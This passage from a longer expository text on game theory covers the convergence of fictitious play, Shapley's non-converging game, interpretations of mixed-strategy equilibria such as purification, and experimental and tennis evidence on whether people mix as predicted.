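The frequencies in matching pennies approach one half, but the individual choices become easier to predict. Around round 10,000, each run of identical choices lasts about 200 rounds, so guessing that a player will repeat the previous choice is nearly always right. Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, use the same game to warn that play can follow a fixed cycle while the frequencies converge. They also repeat Jordan's point that the players' expectations converge, but their actions and payoffs do not.

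This matters if one player stops following the rule. Suppose he stops, knowing that she continues with fictitious play. Her next choice depends only on his past choices, so he can predict it. If he has shown more Heads than Tails, she will show Head, and he shows Tail. If he has shown more Tails, she will show Tail, and he shows Head. If he has shown equally many, she will repeat her last choice, and he shows the opposite. He wins every round after the first. His choices run Head, Tail, Tail, Head, Head, Tail, Tail and so on, and hers soon alternate between two Heads and two Tails. Both players' frequencies of Head and Tail approach one half, as in equilibrium, but she loses a dollar a round.

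This doesn't contradict Robinson's theorem, which assumes that both players follow the rule. But it does mean that frequencies near the equilibrium are not evidence that a player is safe. How exploitable she is in the next round depends on how well her opponent can predict her choice, and her choices can follow a predictable pattern even when their totals are balanced.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors, which both players choose in the first round and never again. From then on, the players have seen the same history and have the same unique best response, so they always choose the same action and every round is a draw. They play a long run of Rock, then a slightly longer run of Paper, then a slightly longer run of Scissors, and so on. The frequencies of these three actions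 approach one third each, but someone who watched a few of the runs could beat either player in almost every round.

### How fast do the frequencies converge?

In matching pennies, the total exploitability after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least this fast in zero-sum games. Robinson's proof gives a bound of t to the power −1/(m + n − 2) when the players have m and n actions. This matches the conjecture when each player has two actions but gets much weaker as the number of actions grows.

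The conjecture is false. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted it in 2014 for cases where an adversary breaks every tie. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a zero-sum game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the total shrinks only like t to the power −1/3. For every whole number k ≥ 2, Abernethy and colleagues constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the total shrinks like t to the power −1/k, so the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. A computer has checked their proof. For k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and reducing the total tenfold takes a hundred million times as many rounds.

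Players who adjust continuously, instead of once a round, approach the mixed equilibrium faster. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Christopher Harris with a 1998 proof that continuous adjustment converges at a rate of 1/T, where T is the time elapsed.

### Shapley's game

The frequencies need not converge at all if the players' interests are only partly opposed. Shapley proved this with the three-by-three game in which she prefers outcome A, he prefers B and both want to avoid C. Starting from Top and Left, fictitious play repeats six pairs in a fixed order:

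| Run | She plays | He plays | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Top | Left | A |
| 2 | Top | Right | B |
| 3 | Bottom | Right | A |
| 4 | Bottom | Middle | B |
| 5 | Centre | Middle | A |
| 6 | Centre | Left | B |

Shapley worked out the case where each player gets 1 for their favourite outcome and 0 for the others. The run lengths follow from how often the row player has played each row. The column player switches from Left to Right at the end of run 1, when Top has caught up with Centre. Run 2 adds to Top. He switches again at the end of run 3, when Bottom has caught up with Top, so Bottom is then ahead of Centre by the length of run 2. Run 4 extends that lead by its own length. He switches for the third time at the end of run 5, when Centre has caught up with Bottom, so run 5 must be as long as runs 2 and 4 together, ignoring fractions of a round.

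Each run is as long as the runs one and three places before it combined. The ratio of each run's length to the previous one's therefore approaches the number θ with θ³ = θ² + 1, which is about 1.466. A full set of six runs takes nearly ten times as long as the previous set.

In matching pennies the runs also grow, but only by two rounds each time, so any single run eventually makes up a negligible part of the history. In Shapley's game each run, when it ends, makes up about 32 per cent of all the rounds so far, so it can always change the frequencies a lot. When she stops playing a row, she has played it in about 59 per cent of all rounds, and the other two in about 28 and 13 per cent. By the time she stops playing the next row, that row's share has risen to about 59 per cent. Her frequencies keep circling the equilibrium mixture of one third each and never approach it.

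Neither player has reason to regret this. The outcome is always A or B, never C. In the long run, each player gets their favourite outcome between 41 and 59 per cent of the time, whereas in equilibrium they would get it only a third of the time.

Shapley's proof doesn't depend on how players break ties, and it works for a class of payoffs with this order of preference. Krishna and Sjöström extend the result to almost all games, using the continuous version and assuming that play eventually repeats a fixed sequence of action pairs. A fixed set of linear equations then gives the lengths of the runs in each repetition from those in the previous one. If both players use at least three actions, these equations almost always make the runs grow exponentially, as in Shapley's game, so the frequencies don't converge. Zero-sum games are exceptions because their payoffs satisfy exact relations that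 the payoffs of a typical game do not.

### Frequencies that never settle on one point

Even in a zero-sum game, getting closer to the set of equilibria doesn't mean getting closer to any particular equilibrium. In one of Moon's examples the column player has a safe action. Her payoffs are:

| | Head | Tail | Safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Head** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Tail** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

He holds her to the game's value of 1/4 by always choosing the safe action. She can guarantee 1/4 by showing Head with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so every mixture in that range is an equilibrium strategy for her.

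Suppose they use fictitious play, and she is showing Head while her share of Heads is in that range. He chooses the safe action, which pays her the same for Head and Tail, so her preference doesn't change and she keeps showing Head. Once her share passes 3/4, he starts showing Tail, and after a few rounds she prefers Tail. Her share falls back into the range, he returns to the safe action, and she keeps showing Tail until her share drops below 1/4. Each crossing triples the number of rounds played. If she reaches 3/4 after 1,000 rounds, she will show Tail for about the next 2,000.

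Moon proves that a player's frequencies can't converge to a point in any zero-sum game that meets three conditions, however the players break ties. The conditions are that neither player has a strictly dominated action, that her equilibrium mixtures fill a region instead of a point or a thin slice, and that each of those mixtures uses all her actions. The proof also requires her frequencies to start outside the region, as they do if she has no prior beliefs. Her frequencies then never settle, so she can't rely on their settling as a sign that she has learned the equilibrium.

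### Do other learning rules do better?

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested fictitious play and five other learning rules, chosen to differ in how much information and sophistication they require. In the simplest, players repeat choices that have earned high payoffs. In the most sophisticated, they predict what their opponent will learn to do next and reply to that. The other three are replicator dynamics, which comes from population biology, and two versions of a rule that combines several of these ideas and fits experimental data well.

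They generated 1,000 random games with 20 actions for each player and ran each rule from 100 starting points in every game. They predicted how often a rule would fail to settle from the arrangement of best responses alone, dividing the number of actions each player has in cycles by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. For example, the prediction is 2/3 for a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle that includes two actions for each player.

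This crude measure explained more than three quarters of the variation for every rule. It predicted too many failures for fictitious play, because fictitious play often finds mixed equilibria and best-response dynamics never can. Replacing the payoff of each best response with 1 and all other payoffs with 0 made the fit almost perfect for the other five rules. So the remaining errors come largely from the sizes of the payoffs, which the arrangement of best responses leaves out.

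Cycles are also normal when players compete. When two players have ten actions each and their payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of random games have no best-response cycle. Pangallo and colleagues conclude that equilibrium is usually an unrealistic assumption in complicated, competitive games. This follows if real games resemble random ones. They acknowledge that real games may not, since people design the rules of markets and auctions, but say that someone would then need to explain what makes real games special.

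### Predicting a cycle instead of a point

If play doesn't settle, a theory could predict the set of actions among which it moves. Walunj, Singhal and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Cycle*, define such a set. An equilibrium cycle gives each player a set of actions with three properties:

- Stability: as long as the others stay within their sets, each player has an action in their own set that beats everything outside it.
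- Unrest: at every combination of actions from the sets, some player gains by switching to another action in their own set.
- Minimality: no smaller sets have the first two properties.

In one of their examples, two firms place advertising banners along a one-mile road. The first banner that drivers pass holds their attention until they reach the second, which holds it to the end of the road. Two banners in the same place earn nothing. Each firm does best just beyond its rival, so they leapfrog along the road until one passes the halfway point. The other then does better by going back to the start, and the process repeats. The equilibrium cycle is the first half of the road for both firms, but the game also has a mixed equilibrium in which they randomize their positions over roughly the first 63 per cent.

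The definition of an equilibrium cycle doesn't require best responses to exist, which is useful here because no point beyond the rival is the closest one. In finite games, the concept is closely related to an older idea of Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull, a set of actions that contains all the best responses to itself. A game can have both an equilibrium cycle and a pure equilibrium outside it, in which case where play ends up depends on where it starts.

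An equilibrium cycle identifies which actions to expect, but not how often. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors it includes all three actions for both players, so it rules nothing out. It can also leave out an action that a sensible player would choose. Rasmusen's army gets 4 from an unexpected attack and 0 from an expected one. Suppose it gets 3 from defending. The best reply to a known preparation is always to attack the other place, so the equilibrium cycle consists of the two attacks and the two preparations. If the army and its enemy take turns moving around this cycle, the army averages 2, whereas in every equilibrium of the zero-sum version it always defends and gets 3.

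Walunj and colleagues state that when best responses exist, an equilibrium cycle always contains a mixed equilibrium. The army's game is a counterexample, because their definition of a cycle covers only replies to pure actions, and defence is the best reply only to a mixture. Fictitious play does reach defence. Once the enemy has prepared in each place at least a quarter of the time, neither attack averages more than 3, so the army defends.

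## Why would an indifferent player keep to the equilibrium probabilities?

In Les Étrennes, if the father holds an even number one time in five, the son averages 4/5 of an écu whatever he guesses. In equilibrium the son must still guess "even" exactly one time in five. He gains nothing by keeping to that frequency, but it leaves the father with no better choice than the father's own mixture.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, states the general problem that a player in equilibrium needs to randomise only to keep the others from deviating, not for his own benefit. Aumann also finds it hard to accept that serious people would make important decisions by flipping a coin.

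Game theorists have mostly replied by asking what the probabilities describe. They could describe a lottery the player actually runs, small differences in taste, the opponent's uncertainty, or the shares of a population that choose each action. The interpretation affects the claim that a pure action is unsafe, since players have to randomise only if they run a real lottery.

### Hiding the choice

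In Milchtaich's account, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the lottery literally, as protection against being found out. In a zero-sum game, this gives the son a reason to choose exactly 1/5. He is indifferent only if he is sure that his father holds an even number one time in five. If he isn't sure, he can choose the mixture that guarantees him the most, which is also 1/5. He does this out of caution, so the argument won't persuade a son who is confident that he can predict his father's choice.

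Concealment explains much less when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Here again is the cyclic game in which the row player's equilibrium mixture differs from her most secure one:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In equilibrium, she plays Top with probability 3/4 and gets an average payoff of 3, while her most secure mixture has her play it half the time. If she expects him to learn her probabilities and respond with his best choice, she should play Top slightly less than 3/4 of the time. He then prefers Left, and her average payoff is nearly 4. She would therefore benefit if he learned her mixture, so a wish for secrecy can't be why she chooses 3/4.

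### Small private differences in payoffs

John Harsanyi gave a different answer in 1973. The payoffs in a table are never exactly right, because people's tastes vary a little from one occasion to the next, and each player knows his own tastes better than his opponent's. Harsanyi showed that this small uncertainty can produce the equilibrium frequencies even when nobody randomises. Game theorists call this purification.

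For example, suppose that in Les Étrennes the son gets a small bonus of ε × s for guessing "even", whether or not he is right, and the father gets a bonus of ε × t for holding an even number. The numbers s and t are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The son knows only s, and the father knows only t.

Let p be the probability that the son guesses "even", as it looks to the father, and q the probability that the father holds an even number, as it looks to the son. The son expects 4q + εs from "even" and 1 − q from "odd", so he guesses "even" if

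s > (1 − 5q)/ε.

The father expects to pay 4p − εt if he holds an even number and 1 − p if he holds an odd one, so he chooses even if

t > (5p − 1)/ε.

Since s and t are uniform, the chance that each exceeds its threshold is 1 minus the threshold. This gives two equations, p = 1 − (1 − 5q)/ε and q = 1 − (5p − 1)/ε, with the solution

p = (5 + 4ε + ε²)/(25 + ε²) and q = (5 − 4ε + ε²)/(25 + ε²).

| Size of bonus, ε | Son guesses "even" | Father holds even |
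| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.01 | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Limit as ε shrinks to 0 | 20% | 20% |

At ε = 0.1, the son guesses "even" whenever s is above 0.784, and the father holds an even number whenever t is above 0.816. Neither draws a token. Each has a single best action unless his number falls exactly on the threshold, which has probability zero.

The son doesn't need to know that the right frequency is 1/5, because at the father's frequency sons with large bonuses guess "even" and those with small ones don't. If the father held an even number 20 per cent of the time, every son with a bonus would guess "even", and at 18 per cent none would. At 18.4 per cent, about 22 per cent of them do.

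The argument works for any continuous distribution between 0 and 1, not just the uniform one. Both thresholds must lie in that range, since otherwise one player's choice would be certain and the other would exploit it. Each player is indifferent at its threshold, so p exceeds 1/5 by at most ε/5, and q falls below 1/5 by at most ε/5. With ε = 0.1, the son's frequency is between 20 and 22 per cent.

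Harsanyi proved a general version for almost all finite games and almost all their mixed equilibria. If the payoffs are subject to small, independent variations with smooth distributions, the game has an equilibrium close to the mixed one in which each player has a strictly best action, given his own payoffs. Aumann summarizes this as "nobody really randomizes".

The son can safely play a pure action only while his bonus stays private. A son with s = 0.9 expects 0.83 from "even" and 0.82 from "odd", so he guesses "even" for certain. If his father knew the bonus, the father would hold an odd number, and the son would get only the 0.09 bonus. The players' private numbers must also be independent. If the two numbers were always equal, each player would know the other's payoffs exactly, and the players would be back in an ordinary cyclic game where both have to mix.

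In a longer game, the bonuses also have to change from stage to stage. If the son's bonus stayed the same all year and he kept acting on it, his father could predict all his later guesses from the first.

Harsanyi's argument answers the objection that the player has no reason to choose as he does, but the incentive it gives him is small. At ε = 0.1, no son gains more than 0.08 of an écu by choosing the right action instead of the wrong one. Reducing ε brings the frequencies closer to 1/5 but weakens the incentive proportionally. The argument also assumes that the two players are already in equilibrium in the game with bonuses, so it doesn't explain how the father comes to expect the right frequency.

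### Reasons that don't affect the payoffs

A player can also base his choice on something that has no effect on his payoff. The son might guess "even" if he woke up at a minute ending in 0 or 1, which happens about one morning in five. To a father who doesn't know when his son woke, this looks the same as drawing tokens from a bag.

Someone who is indifferent might not need a reason to guess "even", so it may not matter that waking at 7:21 isn't one. People usually have reasons for what they choose, but they do also say that they just felt like it. It is harder to explain why the pattern should produce the right frequency. If the son started waking at exactly seven every day, he would always guess "even", and his own payoffs would give him no incentive to find another rule as long as his father hadn't noticed. Harsanyi's bonuses don't have this problem, because they enter the payoffs.

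The private information also has to be varied enough to produce the required probabilities. This is easy with a handful of actions, but approximate purification becomes harder when each player can choose from a continuum, such as any price. Khan and Zhang showed in 2014 that such games are guaranteed to have a pure equilibrium exactly equivalent to a given mixed one only if the players' signals meet a demanding condition called saturation. *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games* (2021) weakens this condition by requiring the pure strategy to be only approximately equivalent.

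### The mixture as the opponent's uncertainty

Aumann drops Harsanyi's bonuses. In matching pennies, he says, each player knows what he himself will do, but assigns probability one half to each of the other's actions and knows that the other does the same for his. On this reading, the son's 1/5 is the father's belief about what the son will do, and the son may already have decided on "odd".

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows when such beliefs form an equilibrium. It calls a player's probabilities for the other's actions his conjecture. In a two-player game, the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, meaning that he maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs. Neither player has to know that the other knows these things.

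Suppose the father conjectures that his son guesses "even" with probability p, and the son conjectures that his father holds an even number with probability q. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the father thinks both guesses are possible. He knows that his son is rational and knows his son's conjecture, so both guesses must be best responses to q, which requires q = 1/5. The same argument from the son's side gives p = 1/5.

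The father can't be sure of his son's guess either. If he were sure of "odd", he would hold an even number. His son, knowing the father's conjecture, would expect an even number and guess "even", and the father would know that too.

Aumann and Brandenburger also observe that if each player is rational and knows what the other will do, their choices form a pure equilibrium. A cyclic two-by-two game has no pure equilibrium, so two rational players can't both know what the other will do. One of them can know, and he profits from it if their interests are opposed.

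The assumption that a player knows what the other thinks is strong. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate it with a woman buying a car, an example they admit has its pros and cons. She knows the salesman's statistics about how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. With three or more players, they need still stronger assumptions, including that everyone's conjectures are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

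Aumann's own paper doesn't assume that the players know each other's conjectures. It assumes that their rationality is common knowledge and that they have a common prior, which means that their beliefs would be the same if they had the same information. He proves that the distribution of their actions is then a correlated equilibrium, the kind in which players can act on private recommendations from a shared random device. In Les Étrennes this leads back to 1/5. Give the four pairs of choices these probabilities:

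| | Father holds even | Father holds odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Son guesses "even"** | w | x |
| **Son guesses "odd"** | y | z |

Each player knows his own choice, and it must be a best response given what he then believes about the other:

- When the son guesses "even", he must not do better with "odd", so x ≤ 4w.
- When the father holds an even number, he must not pay less with an odd one, so 4w ≤ y.
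- When the son guesses "odd", he must not do better with "even", so 4y ≤ z.
- When the father holds an odd number, he must not pay less with an even one, so z ≤ 4x.

Together these give x ≤ 4w ≤ y ≤ z/4 ≤ x. The chain starts and ends with x, so all its terms are equal, and the probabilities are w = 1/25, x = y = 4/25 and z = 16/25. The same probabilities would result if each player independently drew "even" with probability 1/5.

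In other games a correlated equilibrium can differ from every mixed one, and Aumann therefore considers mixed equilibria "quite special". In a mixed equilibrium, the players act as if each always knew exactly what the other believes about him. Shapley's three-by-three game shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the six cells with outcome A or B are equally likely, and each player knows only their own action. If the row player is about to play Top, she thinks the column player is equally likely to play Left or Right. With A, B and C worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, Top earns her 9.5, Bottom 5 and Centre 4.5, so she strictly prefers Top. The same reasoning applies to her other actions and to his. Each player can partly predict the other's action, and both do better than in the mixed equilibrium. They never get C, and she averages 9.5 instead of 6.3.

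This argument depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann shows that without it, almost anything can happen. He gives a zero-sum game with a saddle point worth 1 to the row player, where each player can still expect to win 3 because their beliefs contradict each other.

Even with equilibrium beliefs, this reading predicts little about what anyone does. The father believes that "even" has a probability of 1/5, but both guesses are best responses for the son, so he may choose either. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, would not count that as a defect, since he sees game theory as a study of the concepts people use in reasoning about conflict, not an attempt to predict behaviour. He objects that game theorists describe a strategy as a plan of action but don't use the term consistently in that sense, and mixed strategies are one of his three cases. He thinks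 an equilibrium strategy describes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. For example, the father's plan to hold an odd number makes sense only if he thinks his son guesses "even" at least one time in five. That belief is part of the equilibrium, even if the son's own plan is to say "odd".

### The mixture as shares of a population

If the salesman's statistics are accurate, they describe how different customers behave, and no single customer has to vary her behaviour. Osborne interprets matching pennies the same way. Half the row players always show Head and the other half always show Tail, and the column players are also split evenly. Each game pairs a random row player with a random column player, so each faces an opponent who shows Head with probability 1/2, as if everyone tossed a coin.

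In the population reading of Les Étrennes, one son in five always guesses "even" and the others always guess "odd". A son loses nothing by his fixed habit if the father knows these shares but not which guess this son always makes. A father who plays his own son every day will soon learn the habit, so the population reading suits games between strangers but fits badly when the same two people play repeatedly.

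The indifference objection also applies to groups. Suppose 30 per cent of sons guess "even" while one father in five holds an even number. Sons average 4/5 whichever they guess, so none has a reason to change. The fathers do have a reason, since they lose 0.7 on average with an odd number and 1.2 with an even one. As they move to odd numbers, "even" becomes the worse guess, and fewer sons choose it. Its share keeps falling while fewer than one father in five holds an even number, so it can drop well below 20 per cent before enough fathers switch back. Whether the shares settle at 1/5 depends on how people adjust, as it did when two players learned from each other's past choices.

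### When the opponent may find out the mixture

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine von Neumann and Morgenstern's concealment with Harsanyi's private information. In their model, each player has a private belief about how likely his opponent is to find out his mixture, meaning the probabilities but not the action itself. They prove that in almost all two-player games, every equilibrium that meets a regularity condition has an equilibrium of their model close to it, in which almost every player has a strictly best choice.

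A small chance of discovery is enough to remove the son's indifference. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his father has found out his probabilities and will make the best use of them, and that otherwise his father holds an even number one time in five. If he guesses "even" with probability p, his expected winnings are

0.9 × 4/5 + 0.1 × (the smaller of 4p and 1 − p).

This is 0.72 if he always makes the same guess, 0.77 if he tosses a fair coin, and 0.80 if he guesses "even" one time in five. Any positive chance of discovery makes 1/5 strictly his best choice, and he can achieve it only by drawing lots.

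In the game where the row player's equilibrium probability of Top is 3/4, the same reasoning explains why she would stay close to it, which concealment alone couldn't. If the column player finds out that she plays Top with probability p, he replies with Left when p is below 3/4, and she earns 1 + 4p. When p is above 3/4, he replies with Right, and she earns 5 − 4p. If he doesn't find out and plays Left half the time, she earns 3 whatever she does. So however small the chance of discovery, she wants p to be below 3/4 but as close to it as possible. In every cyclic two-by-two game, her payoff from being found out rises with p until his reply changes and falls afterwards, and his reply changes exactly at her equilibrium probability.

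In the concert game, where the players want to go to the same concert, discovery has the opposite effect. If the woman, who prefers Bach, thinks the man will find out her plans, she should choose Bach for certain, since he will follow her and she will get 2. The mixed equilibrium survives only if he chooses Bach slightly less than a third of the time. Women who think discovery unlikely then choose Stravinsky, and the rest choose Bach. Each woman makes a definite choice, and the probabilities in her mixed strategy describe only the man's uncertainty about which kind of woman he is facing.

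In Reny and Robson's interpretation, a mixture is generally a combination of deliberate randomising by the player and the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. They show that the deliberate part remains when the actions in an equilibrium's support contain a cycle of best replies.

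## Do people mix in the predicted proportions?

When people play the same cyclic zero-sum game many times, equilibrium theory predicts that every action a player uses will earn the same on average, and that the player's earlier choices will not help predict the next one. A player can mix in the right proportions and still be predictable, as in fictitious play.

### O'Neill's card game

Barry O'Neill published the best-known laboratory test in 1987. Each of two players secretly picks one of four cards: Ace, Two, Three or Joker. The first player wins if both pick the Joker or if they pick two different number cards (the Ace counts as a number card). Otherwise the second player wins. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the Joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent. Against that mixture, the first player wins 40 per cent of rounds with any card, since the Joker wins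 against the Joker and a number card wins against the other two number cards.

O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got five cents. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) lists each player's results. On average, the first players picked the Joker 36 per cent of the time and the second players 43 per cent, which is close to the prediction. Individual players were often much further from it, with shares ranging from 16 to 72 per cent. If everyone had drawn cards with the equilibrium probabilities, about two of the 50 players should have been below 30 or above 50 per cent, but 14 were.

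Walker and Wooders also tested whether each player won equally often with the Joker and with the number cards. Their test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty (the 5 per cent level), so chance alone should produce two or three rejections among 50 players, but they found ten. The players' choices were also too easy to predict. Fifteen players failed a test of whether each choice was independent of earlier ones, and 13 of those switched between the Joker and the number cards too often. Psychologists have found the same habit in people who try to make up random sequences.

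Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, had already found strong evidence that players' choices in this experiment depended on their own earlier ones. Several players also responded to their opponents' past choices. Brown and Rosenthal found no evidence that players got closer to equilibrium with experience. They thought the players didn't believe their opponents were mixing as the theory says. This seems a fair reading, because a player gains nothing by studying the past choices of an opponent who draws cards at random.

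### When one prize is bigger

The own-payoff result is harder on the theory, because most people's intuition points the other way. In 1995 Jack Ochs published an experiment with three versions of this game, in which X was 1, 4 or 9:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time in every version, while the column player chooses Right 50, 80 and then 90 per cent of the time as X rises. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes Ochs's experiment, in which sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds. They kept the same role, and Ochs matched them at random in each round. The row players chose Up more often when X was larger.

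Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber found the same thing in 2000 with students at Caltech. They multiplied the payoffs by ten and paid them in cents. Averaging the sessions that Goeree and colleagues list gives:

| Top prize | Up, predicted | Up, actual | Left, predicted | Left, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 cents | 50% | 64% | 10% | 23% |
| 40 cents | 50% | 55% | 20% | 33% |

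The second row is based on only two sessions, in which the row players chose Up 46 and 64 per cent of the time. The first row is based on six sessions, and the row players chose Up more than 60 per cent of the time in each.

Both sides earned more than they would have in equilibrium. With a top prize of 90 cents, the equilibrium is worth 9 cents a round to the row player and 5 to the column player. At the actual frequencies, they averaged about 15.9 and 5.8. Both could gain because the game is not zero-sum and the column players chose Left more often than they should have. That mistake cost the column players only about 0.6 cents a round compared with always choosing Right. The row players gave up more, since always choosing Up would have earned them 20.4 cents a round if the column players hadn't reacted.

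### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed an explanation in 1995, which they called quantal response equilibrium. It assumes that people make mistakes, but make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the most common version, a player whose expected payoffs from Up and Down are u and d chooses Up with probability

e^(u/μ) / (e^(u/μ) + e^(d/μ)).

The number μ measures how noisy the choices are. As μ approaches 0, the probability that the player picks the better action approaches 1, and as μ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. Each player's expected payoffs depend on the other's noisy choices, and an equilibrium is a pair of probabilities in which each is the noisy response to the other.

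This is enough to make a player's own payoffs affect how she plays. Suppose X is 9. If the row player chose Up half the time, Left and Right would earn the column player the same, so he would choose each half the time, not Right 90 per cent of the time. Up would then be far better for her. He favours Right only if she chooses Up more than half the time, and she favours Up only if he chooses Right less than 90 per cent of the time. So in any quantal response equilibrium, she chooses Up more than 50 per cent of the time and he chooses Right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. The Caltech students chose Up 64 per cent of the time and Right 77 per cent, which fits this pattern.

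According to Goeree and colleagues, the model on its own predicts too large an effect. Risk aversion could explain the difference, because a risk-averse player values a prize of 90 cents at less than nine times a prize of 10 cents. They tested this idea with a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one, with payoffs in cents:

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
| --- | --- | --- |
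| **Up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the ordinary equilibrium, the row player chooses Up with a probability of 53 per cent, and the column player chooses Right with the same probability. Noise alone can't push Right below 50 per cent if the players are risk neutral. If Right were below 50 per cent, Down would pay the row player more, so she would mostly choose Down. Right would then pay the column player more, so he would mostly choose Right, which contradicts the assumption that Right is below 50 per cent.

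In the experiment, 68 people played ten rounds each. The column players chose Right only 35 per cent of the time and favoured the safe action in all six sessions. A model with both noise and risk aversion fits these results well. Its estimate of risk aversion is 0.44, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 0.5 means valuing money by its square root. The estimates for the Ochs and Caltech experiments are 0.42 and 0.43. The same 68 people and a few others also chose between safe and risky lotteries, which gave a lower estimate of 0.31.

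The risk aversion estimates agree closely, but the noise estimates range from 0.010 to 0.150 across the three experiments. Goeree and colleagues attribute this range to differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures. So the model explains the direction of people's departures from equilibrium better than it predicts how noisy a new group's choices will be.

### Choices that go round in circles

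Learning rules such as fictitious play give another prediction, since in some games they circle the mixed equilibrium without ever reaching it. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, looked for this in the laboratory. They used rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action called Dumb. In both of their versions, the only equilibrium gives Dumb a probability of one half. In one version, common learning rules lead to that equilibrium. In the other, they move away from it and settle into a loop in which nobody plays Dumb. (TASP, the "time average of the Shapley polygon", is the average of the choices made along such a loop.)

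When the stakes were high, people played Dumb less often in the version with the loop, as the learning rules predict, but its frequency stayed well above zero.

In a 2014 study by the same three economists, groups of eight played rock-paper-scissors games in continuous time, with each player earning a payoff against the whole group. When players could change their choices only gradually, the group's mixture moved in clear cycles. The cycles were weak or absent when the game was played in separate rounds. The average over time was fairly close to the equilibrium mixture, so the averages alone would not have shown the cycles.

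### Serving in tennis

Students who play for five cents a round have little time or reason to learn a game well, so Walker and Wooders turned to professional tennis. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver can lean one way or the other before the ball arrives. They illustrate this with a table of the server's chances of winning the point, with hypothetical numbers chosen to resemble real results:

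| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, and the server serves left 8 times in 15 and wins 65 per cent of points. Walker and Wooders had proved, for a class of games that includes tennis, that players in equilibrium treat every point of a match as if it were the only one.

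Researchers can't observe the true payoffs or which way the receiver leans, so they can't calculate the predicted proportions. They can check whether the server wins equally often when serving in each direction. This tests the receiver's mixture, which in equilibrium should equalise the server's chances of winning.

Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top men and divided them into 40 groups by server and side of the court, because the payoffs may differ between groups. Overall, servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right. The two rates differed significantly in only one group, fewer than the two expected by chance. The share of serves to the left varied widely between groups. At Wimbledon in 1974, Ken Rosewall served left on 70 of 75 points from one side of the court.

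The test could detect large errors but would usually miss small ones. In the illustrative game, if receivers leaned left only half the time, servers would win 68.5 per cent of points by serving left and 61 per cent by serving right. A test with 40 sets of serves would detect this error 58 per cent of the time. If receivers leaned left 60 per cent of the time, it would detect the error less than 9 per cent of the time, according to simulations in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023).

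Gauriot and colleagues repeated the study with 465,262 serves from about 3,000 matches, using data from the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. In simulations with this many sets of serves, their test had an 85 per cent chance of detecting receivers who leaned left 65 per cent of the time instead of two thirds. Against such receivers, servers would win 65.4 per cent of points in one direction and 64.6 per cent in the other.

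The men passed even this test. The test has a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal win rates only once for men's first serves, but in 45 per cent of the runs for women's. Servers facing higher-ranked women won equally often in both directions, but those facing lower-ranked women clearly did not. Gauriot and colleagues suspect the difference between men and women comes from the faster serve in men's tennis. A man who leans the wrong way too often may lose too many matches to appear in the data.

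Both studies found that servers change direction too often, which makes them predictable. Walker and Wooders found this even among the best men. Gauriot and colleagues found it among both men and women, and estimate that a player who serves left and right equally often overall, and has just served right, will serve right again 42 per cent of the time if he is a man and 34 per cent if she is a woman. Higher-ranked men serve more randomly, but rank makes no clear difference among women.

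### A challenge to the tennis results

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute both conclusions. They argue that repeating the last serve may help the server, because the movement is fresh, or help the receiver for the same reason. Either effect changes the payoffs from one point to the next, so a player in equilibrium could serve in a partly predictable order.

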